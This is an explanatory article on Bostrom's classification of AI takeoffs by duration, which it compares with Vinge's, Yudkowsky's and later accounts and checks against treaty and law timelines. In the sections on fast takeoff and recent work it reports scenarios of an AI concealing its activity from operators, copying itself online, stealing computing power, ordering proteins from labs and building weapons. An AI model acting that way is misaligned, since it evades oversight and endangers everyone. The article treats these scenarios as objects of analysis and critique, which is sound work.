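# Fast, Moderate and Slow AI Takeoff: Classifying the Transition to Superintelligence by How Long It Takes

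## What the three categories measure

A takeoff in artificial intelligence (AI) is the transition from a machine that roughly matches a person in general ability to one far beyond all of humanity combined. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible takeoffs into three classes by how long they last. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Duration mattered to him because it limits what people have time to do. Governments can negotiate treaties and try out laws over several decades, but in an afternoon they can do little beyond what they have already prepared.

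At the start of chapter 4 (p. 62), Bostrom asks how long it would take to get from machines with some form of human equivalence in general reasoning to a machine that is radically superintelligent. He warns against confusing this with how far off human-level machines are. One person may expect human-level AI to take another century but think the takeoff will then take only a week, while someone else may expect human-level AI in five years and a takeoff that lasts fifty. Both positions are coherent, and evidence that human-level AI is near is not by itself evidence that the takeoff will be fast.

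In the caption to his diagram on page 63, Bostrom also asks how large a fraction of the world economy will take part in the takeoff, which the diagram does not show. A two-year takeoff could happen inside one company while most other businesses carried on as before, or it could involve thousands of firms that all use and improve the machines. Both would be moderate takeoffs. He calls the start date, the duration and the economic share related but distinct, and his three categories are based only on duration.

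### The curve and its landmarks

The diagram plots the intellectual capability of the most advanced machine intelligence against time. The curve rises through a series of levels, the lowest of which is the human baseline. Bostrom defines this baseline as the effective ability of a representative adult with the information sources and technological aids of a developed country. He fixes it at its 2014 level so that later gains in human ability would not move it. The takeoff begins when a machine roughly matches this baseline.

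The civilization baseline is well above it and represents the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, again as of 2014. Takeoff continues past this baseline and ends when the machine reaches strong superintelligence, a level vastly greater than humanity's combined ability. The machine may keep improving after that.

Bostrom also marks a crossover, which, unlike the baselines, depends on who is improving the system. After this point, the improvement comes mainly from the system's own work. He says only that a system may pass it during the takeoff. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, gives the order in the drawing as human level, crossover, civilization baseline, strong superintelligence, and says the curve is probably an example, not a prediction.

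*Superintelligence 6* illustrates the crossover with an example. Suppose that Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Google's own staff also search the web, perhaps for a couple of minutes a day, or 0.5% of their working hours. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast as the last, which is too little feedback to matter much. If Google's products also organized its employees' thoughts, fed them and drove them to work, a 10% improvement in everything at once might make the staff nearly 10% more productive, and Google would then have reached the crossover. Most tools that help to build better tools are very far from it.

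These landmarks are not very exact. In a note on page 273, Bostrom concedes that a system may not reach a baseline at a sharply defined point, but may instead gradually outperform its human developers at more and more of the work of improving it. "Vastly greater" has no number attached either. Two observers of the same events could therefore date the start and end of a takeoff differently, and later writers have disagreed about when it starts. This vagueness matters little for a slow takeoff, since a few uncertain months hardly change a total of forty years, but it matters more for a fast one. If a machine spent half a year overtaking people at one task after another and then became superintelligent in two days, the takeoff would have lasted two days or six months, depending on when in that half-year one judged it to have reached human level.

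### Three classes, sorted by duration

Bostrom's definitions stand on pages 63 and 64. He ties each to the kind of response that it leaves open to people.

| Class | How long the takeoff lasts | Response it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Little beyond preparations already in place |
| Moderate | Months or years | Use of existing institutions and tools, with no time to build new ones |
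| Slow | Decades or centuries | Trial of different approaches in turn, with time for new experts and treaties |

Bostrom bases his view that the duration could vary so much on a ratio on page 65, which he calls merely qualitative: the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals optimization power (the skilled design effort that goes into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (how strongly it resists improvement). Either quantity could change sharply around the human level, for instance because the machine helps design itself or because it can absorb existing computing power and knowledge. The same rise in intelligence might therefore take hours or decades.

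Bostrom concludes from this on page 77 that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely, though he cannot exclude a slow one. He adds in a note on page 274 that there may be no takeoff at all, most likely because of some catastrophe. *Superintelligence 6* accepts his classes but not this forecast. It lays out the argument in ten steps, supplies the assumptions it seems to need, and finds it unconvincing. This disagreement doesn't affect the classes, because takeoffs can be sorted by duration without predicting which kind will happen.

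Bostrom says that he distinguishes the classes by their "steepness". With the start and end of the curve fixed, a shorter takeoff is steeper on average, but its length doesn't determine whether capability rises smoothly or in jumps. Capability might climb evenly for three years, or it might stay almost flat for thirty-five months and then leap in the last one. Both takeoffs are moderate, but people living through the second might not realize until the final month that anything needed a response.

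*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a short guide to the competing senses of the word, reports that some critics would rather measure a takeoff by the work required to align AI systems, that is, to make them pursue the aims their designers intend, than by calendar time. The guide concedes that such work is harder to measure. Legislatures, courts and armies also operate on calendar time, which makes it a natural unit for someone who wants to know what these institutions could do before the takeoff ended.

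### Hard and soft takeoff

Before Bostrom's book, people usually described a takeoff as hard or soft. Much of this vocabulary goes back to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who used the word "singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. In *The Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create such intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end "shortly after", though the essay's abstract doesn't specify how soon.

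The terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" appear in Vinge's *Singularity* (1998), a message that the economist Robin Hanson forwarded to a mailing list. For planning purposes, Vinge listed three possibilities: no singularity, or one that nobody can recognize; a hard takeoff; and a soft takeoff. He gave no durations, but he ranked a "very hard takeoff" through finely distributed computer systems as the most likely outcome and no singularity as the next most likely. He also expected a very gentle takeoff in the scenario he called Metaman, in which something like the internet becomes intelligent. He recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference thought this had already happened centuries ago.

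Vinge (2005) later put a number on the distinction in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*. He described a soft takeoff as one that takes years and whose beginning and end may be debatable. A hard takeoff happens in a very short time, "perhaps less than 100 hours", and without obvious precursors. One hundred hours is a little over four days, so Vinge's hard takeoff is close in duration to Bostrom's fast takeoff. But Vinge's definition also requires surprise, and a three-day takeoff might follow ten years of plain warnings. He saw many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one, whose onset he compared to that of an avalanche or an earthquake.

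In a 2008 essay quoted by Gizmodo, Vinge imagined a research group whose experiment succeeds and transforms the world within hours. He based this possibility partly on the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm, and partly on an analogy with early humans, who could change their surroundings far faster than other animals could. The worm shows that software can spread quickly, but not that intelligence can grow at a similar speed. The analogy with early humans doesn't help determine whether the transition would take hours or years.

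Vinge left everything between 100 hours and "years" without a name. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the theory of AI, argued in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) that few takeoffs should fall in that interval. He first compared putting a constant sum into a bond with reinvesting the returns. With a constant sum, the total grows linearly, *y* = *mt*. With reinvestment, growth is proportional to the current total, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, so the total grows exponentially, *y* = e^(*mt*). An AI that rewrites its own algorithms similarly uses its gains to make further gains, but through a whole chain of such processes. Yudkowsky expected that either each improvement would yield too little further improvement and growth would peter out, or growth would run away, which he called "FOOM". A gradual ascent would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He called this the "soft takeoff keyhole" and thought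 it unlikely that an AI would pass through it.

Yudkowsky set no duration, and said he did not believe any mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff quantitatively. A reader called Phil objected in the comments that someone who cannot make quantitative predictions cannot allow a takeoff of an hour or a day and rule out one of six months. Yudkowsky replied that he was claiming only that the AI would miss the human timescale, and would be either so slow that it looked stuck or so fast that it was a FOOM. In the post, he counts an AI as flatlined if it needs fifty years just to make the changes it already has in mind, even if it would eventually run away. Measured by the calendar, fifty years of steady improvement could be a slow takeoff in Bostrom's sense. In a post the next day, Yudkowsky concluded that nobody can count on warning or on time to react.

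Another commenter on *Hard Takeoff* called the choice a false dichotomy, arguing that the constant *m* in the equation d*y*/d*t* = *my* can take any value, so there is no keyhole and no line between fast and slow. The commenter is right about that equation, since a small enough *m* gives a doubling time of ten years and a larger one gives ten minutes. But Yudkowsky's case rests on the longer chain of feedbacks, for which he wrote no equation. The keyhole looks narrow because the people judging its width live and plan in months and years.

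Bostrom's moderate class covers this neglected interval, in which people have some chance to respond but not much time to work out how. His own example of runaway growth belongs there. On page 76 he supposes that a system's capacity doubles every eighteen months until it starts to contribute substantially to its own design, and that recalcitrance keeps falling in the same way afterwards. Capacity then grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months of that point. The growth comes from the kind of feedback Yudkowsky had in mind, so a takeoff can be explosive in its mechanism without being fast.

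The older terms do not correspond exactly to the newer ones. A three-year takeoff is soft for Vinge but moderate for Bostrom, so "soft" does not mean "slow". "Hard" does not reliably mean "fast" either. LessWrong's *AI takeoff*, a wiki entry on the forum where much of this discussion took place, defines a hard takeoff as one that lasts "minutes, days, or months". A three-month takeoff is hard by that definition but moderate by Bostrom's, and Vinge's 2005 talk does not name takeoffs of that length.

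### Where one class ends and the next begins

Each of Bostrom's definitions in chapter 4 introduces its durations with "such as", so they are examples rather than firm limits. The examples also omit weeks, which fall between the days he gives for a fast takeoff and the months he gives for a moderate one.

Chapter 5, which discusses whether one project could pull decisively ahead of its rivals, opens on page 78 with different ranges. A fast takeoff now takes "hours, days, or weeks" and a slow one "many years or decades". A takeoff of six weeks therefore has no class in chapter 4 but is fast in chapter 5. A takeoff of eight years could be moderate or slow, because chapter 4 includes years in the moderate class. The middle of the moderate class is more consistent, as Bostrom describes a takeoff of one year on page 82 as "medium", his other word for moderate.

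Bostrom does not explain the change, but the two chapters use the durations for different purposes. Chapter 4 classifies a takeoff by what people can do before it ends. In six weeks a cabinet can meet and a regulator can issue orders, so six weeks looks more like a short moderate takeoff than a long fast one. The categories in chapter 5 depend on whether a rival project could begin its own takeoff before the leader finishes. Bostrom considers lags of a few months to a few years typical of important technology projects, so a takeoff of either six days or six weeks would usually end before a rival's began. A takeoff of eight years is long enough for several projects to be under way together, which is enough to count as slow in chapter 5.

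The gap between one week and one month is small compared with the range the scheme covers. A month is about four times as long as a week, while a century is more than fifty million times as long as a minute. The imprecise upper border of the moderate class is a bigger problem, because governments might plan for a takeoff of eight or twelve years, and whether they should expect to have time to build new institutions depends on which side of the border it falls.

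## Fast takeoff: minutes, hours or days

In *The kinetics of an intelligence explosion*, the fourth chapter of his book, Bostrom writes that a fast takeoff would leave people little opportunity to deliberate. They might not notice anything unusual before "the game is already lost" (p. 64). The outcome would depend on preparations they had already made. If the designers had given the machine the wrong aims, for instance, they might have no chance to find and correct the mistake.

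Bostrom says that at the slow end of this range, in a takeoff of several days, people might still manage something simple. He compares this to flicking open the "nuclear suitcase", the briefcase from which a president can order a nuclear strike. Any such act would have to be either elementary or planned in advance, he says, so this exception barely weakens his claim about preparation. A president can order a strike in minutes only because other people spent years building the missiles and writing the plans. Similarly, a government with three days to respond to an AI could cut the power to a data centre if someone had already worked out which one and who could give the order.

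An outsider who believed that a project was close to success could also intervene before the takeoff began. But Bostrom gives a reason on page 68 to doubt that outsiders would know when. Whole brain emulation, meaning software that reproduces a particular scanned brain closely enough to think as it does, has visible milestones. After emulating an insect's brain and then a mouse's, researchers could estimate how far they were from a human one. Other kinds of AI may have no such milestones, and a project may look stuck until a breakthrough shows that it was only a few steps from success. A government that waited for clear evidence might therefore act too late, but acting earlier would risk shutting down a project that was nowhere near success.

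### How a takeoff could be so short

Bostrom's fastest scenarios happen after the crossover, when the machine does most of the work of improving itself. If its recalcitrance stays at a constant value *k* and it applies all its intelligence to improving itself, its intelligence grows exponentially, like the reinvested bond in Yudkowsky's comparison, and doubles every 0.69*k*. Bostrom thinks this doubling time might be "mere seconds" in some scenarios (p. 74), if the gains come from better algorithms or existing resources. Growth that required new computers or factories would take longer.

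A fast takeoff requires a very short doubling time. If intelligence simply added up across people, a machine at human level would need about thirty-three doublings to match the seven billion people alive in 2014. To get there in a week, it would have to double every five hours. If it doubled every month, it would take nearly three years, which is a moderate takeoff. This estimate is rough, because people's abilities don't really add up like this and strong superintelligence is higher still. But it shows that feedback alone doesn't make a takeoff fast. Recalcitrance must also be very low, and Bostrom offers several reasons why it might be.

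Bostrom suggests that an AI might jump from below human level to far above it if its programmers had solved everything else and finally found a single key idea that had long eluded them (p. 69). He also imagines an AI that combines specialist techniques with a general reasoner and always uses whichever gives the better answer. As long as the general reasoner is worse, improving it has no visible effect. Once it overtakes the specialist techniques, the whole system starts to improve at the general reasoner's pace, although nobody is working any harder.

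He also expects that a new AI may find an overhang, an existing stock of computing power or knowledge that it could absorb quickly. A project whose program ran on a personal computer could scale it up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars (p. 72), and could rent the machines without waiting for a delivery. Scaling up a program that already needed a supercomputer would cost far more. New chip factories take years to build, so only existing computers could contribute to a takeoff of hours or days.

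Bostrom illustrates an overhang of knowledge with the Library of Congress (p. 71). He imagines an AI that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of TextRunner, a University of Washington program that processed 500 million web pages. The AI thinks faster than an adult and remembers more, but it knows much less, so its overall ability is roughly human. Within "a few weeks" it reads and masters everything in the library and becomes at least weakly superintelligent.

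This takes weeks, so it isn't a fast takeoff by the definition in the same chapter. It also doesn't complete the takeoff, since weak superintelligence falls well short of strong superintelligence. On page 70 Bostrom also quotes Yudkowsky imagining an AI that goes from below the dullest human to beyond Einstein in about a month, which is also too slow to count as fast. Finding a missing insight or buying a large number of computers might work more quickly, but Bostrom gives no timetable for either.

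### The argument in ten steps

In outline, the ten steps into which Katja Grace divided the chapter's argument in *Superintelligence 6* are:

1. Growth in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance.
2. Recalcitrance will probably fall or hold steady when AI reaches human level.
3. Optimization power will rise after that point.
4. The ratio of the two will stay high for a while before the crossover.
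5. Either a high ratio will produce explosive growth before the crossover, or the crossover is close.
6. Human-level AI will therefore reach the crossover within minutes to years.
7. After the crossover, optimization power will climb ever faster as the AI improves.
8. Recalcitrance will not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence.
9. The AI will therefore go from the crossover to superintelligence within minutes to years.
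10. The whole transition will therefore probably take minutes to years.

Even if every step holds, the conclusion is compatible with both fast and moderate takeoffs, because none of the steps includes a number that would favour minutes over years. The takeoff would be fast only if the AI got through both stages, from human level to the crossover and from there to superintelligence, within days, and a year's delay in either stage would make it moderate.

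Grace considers step 5 the most controversial. An AI might improve quickly for a while and still be far from doing most of its own development. She notes that Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, objects to this step, arguing that faster thinking would soon have to wait for slower processes.

She also looked for evidence of how extra money and attention affect a technology's progress, since Bostrom expects both to pour in once a machine reaches human level. She picked renewable energy before she knew the results. Funding in the rich countries rose steeply around the early 1980s, after the 1979 oil crisis, yet the measures of technical progress she found showed surprisingly little response, and some were almost straight lines. This is thin evidence about AI because it covers only one technology.

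### Whether an overhang would remain unused

Grace says she put some of her own thoughts in the discussion under her post. The first comment there is an objection to the Library of Congress example. An AI that can read so fast would presumably have read most of the internet already, while its developers were still teaching it to read. The same comment includes an objection to the hardware overhang. If extra computers are cheap and useful, developers will have bought them long before their AI reaches human level. According to another comment, the AI could benefit from an overhang only once anyway.

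One person replied that the ability to use these resources might itself appear suddenly, perhaps because AIs below human level cannot really read, but conceded that the sudden appearance would still need explaining. A human-level AI might also earn or steal money for more computers, though this would matter much less to a government project that already had plenty.

Another reply in the thread argues, without relying on the unread library, that a computer already has superhuman speed and memory, so its overall ability will be far beyond human once its reasoning is as good as a person's. This is a good reason to expect the machine to pass quickly through the human range in reasoning. But its speed and memory might make up for weaker reasoning, in which case it would reach rough parity with people in overall ability before its reasoning matched theirs. Bostrom's takeoff starts at that parity,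 so it would have begun sooner and lasted longer than the reply implies.

Developers have since settled much of the question about the library. They train large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, on enormous quantities of internet text while the models are still well below human level in many respects. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI progress has relied heavily on such text and on demonstrations by experts, and that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Developers now face a shortage of text rather than the large unread stock Bostrom imagined.

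Bostrom's example applies only if an AI reaches human level without having had access to the material, or without having been able to digest it (p. 71). Language models have had access to much of it, but a better model might still learn more from the same text than earlier ones could. That gain is probably smaller than the one he described, in which an AI that knew very little suddenly learned the contents of a great library. In mathematics and programming, developers also have models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. This works quickly where a computer can check the answer, but in biology the check may require a slow experiment.

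The hardware overhang argument has held up better. The sceptics were right that developers would not leave computers idle, but training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the machines that trained it can then run a great many copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that a leading developer's present computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI reaches expert level in this work at roughly today's running costs. The leading companies now employ thousands. Millions of copies would not make research millions of times faster, since they might duplicate one another's work and would have to share the computers needed for experiments. Still, a developer could add a large amount of research labour without buying more computers.

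### One project against the world

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about sudden takeoffs in *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*. Hanson said they disagreed mainly about how local the change would be at the start, not how fast it might eventually become. He agreed that growth could be very quick on a world scale. He thought it possible that a machine in someone's basement would go from knowing hardly anything to taking over the world in "a couple weeks", but he did not believe it would happen.

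Hanson's reason was that innovation usually consists of many small improvements from many places, and a single team needs time to accumulate them. He mentioned Eurisko, a self-modifying program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Its growth slowed and stopped, and Hanson agreed with Lenat that this was because it knew too little. Yudkowsky answered that Lenat had then spent years putting knowledge into another system, Cyc, which had not taken off either. Neither case shows what a more capable system could do with both self-modification and a large store of facts.

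Yudkowsky expected a few large insights to matter most at the start and small gains to come later. He thought an AI would run on chips far faster than neurons, could inspect and rewrite every part of itself, and could test the changes in controlled experiments. It could also buy or steal more computing power. Hanson doubted that general cleverness would be so valuable without a lot of specific knowledge, and Yudkowsky replied that the AI could download much of it from the internet.

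Hanson accepted that brain emulation could bring a sudden jump. If computing was already cheap when researchers finished the last piece of the technology, they could run many emulations at once. He thought this relatively unlikely because computing would probably still be expensive then.

His objection counts against the usual story of an hours-long takeoff, in which a single machine rewrites itself overnight, though it doesn't rule out a short takeoff. If progress depends on thousands of firms, they have to sell their improvements to one another, install them and learn to use them, which would probably take more than a few days even in a very fast economy. Grace reports that Hanson made the same objection in his review of Bostrom's book, doubting that one project could quickly match the world's capacity.

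### The speed of science and engineering

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that scientific and engineering projects don't work on a timescale of days or hours. It also calls Bostrom's arguments circular. In his example of the AI with two parts, the whole system improves rapidly only if the general reasoner is already improving rapidly, and he gives no reason to expect this to happen in days. A small gap between a dull person and a brilliant one also doesn't show how long an AI would take to cross it. A commenter replied that distance and time should be at least somewhat related. That seems right, but it would show only that an AI would cross this gap faster than larger ones, and doing so might still take a year.

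The 2014 *Book review* on the blog Bayesian Investor similarly argues that Bostrom gives a takeoff of days an "implausibly high probability" and hardly checks this against evidence about how intelligence evolved or how software improves. Bostrom concedes that a transition of this size and speed has no historical precedent.

The objection that science moves slowly is most convincing for the period before AI reaches human level, when people still do the research at human speed. Bostrom's takeoff begins only after that, when the AI can increasingly do the work itself. According to the critique, a human-level mind running much faster than real time might make a difference, but it would probably still need to run experiments. Another of its arguments is that an AI would need laboratories, factories, raw materials and legal permits before it could dominate the world, and that these would take years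 or decades to put in place.

A member of the audience had raised the same problem in 2011, saying that a tank factory takes a long time to build however fast one thinks. Yudkowsky replied that an AI might not need human factories. If it could predict how proteins fold, it could email a DNA sequence to a laboratory, receive the proteins seventy-two hours later, and use them to build its own tools. For a mind running a million times faster than ours, those three days would last about eight thousand years.

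In a comment on the 2018 critique, a defender of this scenario suggested that self-replicating machines with a doubling time of 100 seconds could produce a million nuclear missiles in about two hours, using uranium from the sea. Another commenter calculated that each bomb would need the uranium from eighteen cubic kilometres of seawater. That commenter's figures actually give about two cubic kilometres, but a million bombs would still need all the uranium in half the Mediterranean. The defender then suggested lethal viruses instead. A very short doubling time helps little once a machine runs out of material, though an AI might choose a weapon that needs less of it.

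The takeoff ends when the machine reaches strong superintelligence, whether or not it has built anything, so these physical delays don't lengthen it. But they do affect his claim that only prior preparation counts. If a superintelligence needed six months to get the equipment it wanted, people would have six months to act after the takeoff, although against a far cleverer opponent. Humanity would lose within days only if the machine could turn its intelligence into power almost as quickly as it gained it.

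### Hours and days in more recent work

In a 2021 exchange with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky still argued that the end would be very sudden. Christiano expected powerful AI to transform the economy visibly before anything more extreme happened. Yudkowsky wrote that he mainly expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until everybody died "in 3 seconds".

He based this on the idea that a small change can have a large effect at a threshold. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, the pile was almost self-sustaining but produced far less power. Similarly, an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing might appear only two hours before one that could hide everything. The earlier AI would do nothing suspicious, to avoid being caught, so its operators would get no useful warning.

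Yudkowsky's three seconds are how long it takes people to die, and the two hours are the gap between two levels of concealment, so neither is the time from human level to superintelligence. In one of his scenarios, an AI copies itself elsewhere on the internet, steals computing power and runs experiments until it becomes superintelligent. He doesn't say how long this takes, and it could take months. A moderate takeoff could therefore also end before anybody noticed it, if the AI hid well enough.

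*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third. But he defined "fast" by how quickly the world economy doubles, so this is not his estimate for a takeoff of hours or days.

In 2026, Chan and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, considered an intelligence explosion in which years of progress take "months or less", which could include days. They expect great speed mainly because a developer can put better software to work on AI research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually has to wait years for new factories. In the much slower case they calculate, AI does all the research and the returns to research effort stay at the levels estimated from past data. Within about a year and a half, progress would then be ten times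 as fast, and developers would need only five weeks or so for what now takes them a year.

They also point out that training a leading model can take three months or more. A takeoff of a few days would have to happen without a new training run of that length, perhaps through repeated improvements to an already trained model. Chan and colleagues consider this a possible way to avoid the delay, but say it is unclear how much a model can be improved this way.

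A takeoff of days would also have to happen on roughly the computers that already existed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether an intelligence explosion could happen under that constraint. The answer depends heavily on σ, which measures how easily research labour can substitute for computing power. If σ is above 1, extra AI researchers can make up for the lack of extra computers, and an explosion looks at least possible. If σ is below 1, the benefit of adding researchers has a limit. Software progress could then explode only if each advance made the next one so much easier that human researchers alone could have set off the explosion.

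In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations with fixed computing power and human labour. The largest source of uncertainty is how quickly AI becomes more efficient at research tasks it can already do. The 49% figure estimates whether such an explosion happens, not how long it takes, which could be days or years.

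Such models can also produce very short doubling times towards the end of a much longer takeoff. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes a curve that three researchers fitted to world population in 1960, in which the total is proportional to 1/(*t*\* − *t*) and becomes infinite at the date *t*\*. On this curve, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the tenth takes about seventeen hours, and all of them together take two years. All the doublings after the fifth happen in the last twenty-three days. World population has since stopped following the curve, and AI might do so too. But if AI followed such a curve for long enough, most of the doublings could happen within a few weeks even though the takeoff as a whole was moderate.

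The same paper discusses how early an observer could tell this kind of acceleration from steady exponential growth. Chan and colleagues add that AI companies use their newest systems internally first, so outsiders might not see the figures. They want governments to require reports on how much AI research the companies have automated. They also argue that policymakers must prepare their responses "in advance", because progress would outpace normal policymaking. Bostrom thought people would depend on earlier preparations in a takeoff of hours or days, and Chan and colleagues apply much the same reasoning to an explosion that might take months.

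## Slow takeoff: decades or centuries

Advance preparation would matter little in a slow takeoff, though it would decide the outcome of a fast one. Bostrom writes on page 64 that most of it would become obsolete because better solutions would gradually become visible during the takeoff. Over several decades, people could study the actual machines instead of guessing what they would be like.

He lists what they could do with the time (pp. 63–64). They could try different approaches in turn and keep those that worked. Universities could train new experts, and professional bodies could credential them. Groups that felt they were losing out could organize grassroots campaigns, since the news would have time to spread. Governments could develop and deploy new kinds of secure infrastructure, or mass surveillance of AI researchers, if these proved necessary. Countries that feared an arms race could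 negotiate treaties and work out how to enforce them.

Some of these responses don't need decades. A protest movement can form in months, and a student who started university when the takeoff began could be doing useful research within ten years. Treaties and new regulatory systems usually take longer, and trying several in turn takes longer still.

### How long treaties and laws take

Bostrom doesn't say how many years any of these responses would take, but two attempts to control a new technology, one international and one regional, give a rough idea.

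| Effort | Step | Date | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear non-proliferation treaty | First atomic explosion | July 1945 | – |
| | UN General Assembly takes up the spread of nuclear weapons | 1959 | 14 years |
| | Adoption | June 1968 | 23 years |
| | Entry into force | March 1970 | 24½ years |
| EU AI Act | European Commission's proposal | April 2021 | – |
| | Entry into force | August 2024 | 3 years |
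| | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models | August 2026 | 5 years |
| | Duties for high-risk systems | December 2027 and August 2028 | 6½ and 7 years |

The dates of the treaty's adoption and entry into force come from the International Atomic Energy Agency's page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The newspaper To Vima reports that the General Assembly first formally discussed proliferation in 1959. The treaty entered into force about eleven years after that discussion and less than two years after its adoption. Governments that began negotiating on the first day of a takeoff might therefore need only half the time that passed between 1945 and the treaty's entry into force.

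By 1970, however, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all built their own nuclear weapons. The treaty came too late to stop them, although it may have stopped others. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) reports in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* that 191 states now belong to the treaty, more than to any other arms limitation agreement. A comparable agreement on AI might succeed by diplomatic standards and still arrive after several countries had the systems it was meant to prevent.

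The EU AI Act moved faster, partly because the EU already had a parliament, courts and a civil service. Its high-risk duties apply to AI used in areas such as hiring and policing, and to AI built into products that the EU already regulates. They were due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law postponed both dates, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). If the new dates hold, the last of these duties will take effect more than seven years after the Act was proposed.

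These two cases support Bostrom's claim about slow takeoffs, at least for those lasting several decades. A thirty-year takeoff would leave time for a treaty like the one on nuclear weapons, and a twenty-year takeoff would leave time for two successive laws like the AI Act. The cases also suggest that he overestimated how long a takeoff must last for people to build new institutions. He says that a moderate takeoff leaves no time to develop new political systems or surveillance regimes, but an eight-year takeoff, which could count as moderate, would be just long enough for a regional law like the AI Act.

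The AI Act is also a small test of his remark about obsolete preparations. The Commission's 2021 proposal mostly regulated AI according to its use, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, and they added such rules before passing the Act. Part of the proposal had become outdated within two years, but legislators kept the rest. Laws tend to accumulate amendments, so an early law may keep shaping policy long after someone has thought of a better one.

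An older example fits Bostrom's remark more closely. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed that all such software have a back door for the authorities. In a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan recount how court rulings and executive action later undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. They also describe how defences against computer worms developed through experience, as companies started to pay people who reported flaws, tested their software automatically and got better at distributing fixes.

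If most early preparations become obsolete in a slow takeoff, preparing now is most useful for a fast or moderate one. Someone who thinks a slow takeoff is most likely might therefore still plan mainly for the shorter kinds, because people in a slow takeoff could make better plans later.

A slow takeoff would give government institutions decades to adapt, but it wouldn't remove whatever has kept them from adapting so far. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that accumulating veto points and procedural requirements have weakened the US government's ability to carry out policy. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point to air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the consequences of not modernizing it have become obvious.

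### The base-rate argument

Bostrom sets out an argument for a slow takeoff before disagreeing with it (p. 65). He says some readers will think a slow takeoff the most probable, a moderate one less so, and a fast one "utterly implausible". History seems to support them. Nothing has ever transformed the world and displaced humans as the cleverest species in an hour or two. The nearest parallels are the Agricultural Revolution, which took centuries to millennia, and the Industrial Revolution, which took decades to centuries. The base rate for a change this large at the speed of a fast or moderate takeoff is therefore zero.

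But this rate comes from only two cases. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no quick transitions in two cases, it gives a one in four chance that the next will be quick. By this crude estimate, a quick transition is far from utterly implausible.

By Bostrom's figures, the Industrial Revolution was roughly ten times as fast as the Agricultural Revolution. If the next transition were ten times faster again, it would take years to decades, which could make it either moderate or slow. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, but the same history that gives a base rate of zero is also weak evidence that transitions are getting shorter.

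A more serious weakness is that both revolutions changed how whole societies lived and worked, whereas Bostrom's takeoff is a change in the ability of the most advanced machine. An eighteenth-century engineer could greatly improve a steam engine in one workshop while most of the world still used horses and oxen. The time steam power took to transform the economy is therefore much better evidence of how quickly societies adopt an invention than of how quickly the best engine could improve.

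### Why Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable

Bostrom describes some slow ways of increasing intelligence, but they depend on human biology or human organizations (pp. 66–67). Better nutrition has already produced most of its benefits outside the poorest countries. Selecting embryos for intelligence could go further, but the children would have to grow up before they could contribute, and he thinks this delay counts strongly against a fast or moderate takeoff. Improvements in organizations and networks raise humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percent a year, and at 2% it would take thirty-five years to double. He finds it hard to see how even radical reforms could produce anything faster than a slow takeoff, since people run these organizations at human speed.

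Improving machine intelligence would not require waiting for people to grow up. Bostrom expects optimization power to rise once machines reach human level, and thinks recalcitrance may fall, so he concludes that a takeoff, if it happens, "will likely be explosive" (p. 65).

Bostrom concedes that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded" (p. 77). He says nobody knows how hard it would be to improve the software of a human-level machine, and more hardware may be difficult to get. For example, the first such machine might come from a large project that already used expensive supercomputers, when computer prices were no longer falling as fast as before. He adds that brain emulations or their human supporters might campaign for rules against copying them or experimenting on them (p. 69). Such rules would increase recalcitrance even if the engineering were easy.

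*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio on another possible obstacle. Bengio thought AI research might one day run into a wall of exponentially growing complexity, which human intelligence may also face. This could explain why whales and elephants aren't superintelligent despite having bigger brains than ours. If so, computers might become as smart as people and have quick access to far more knowledge, but not go much further.

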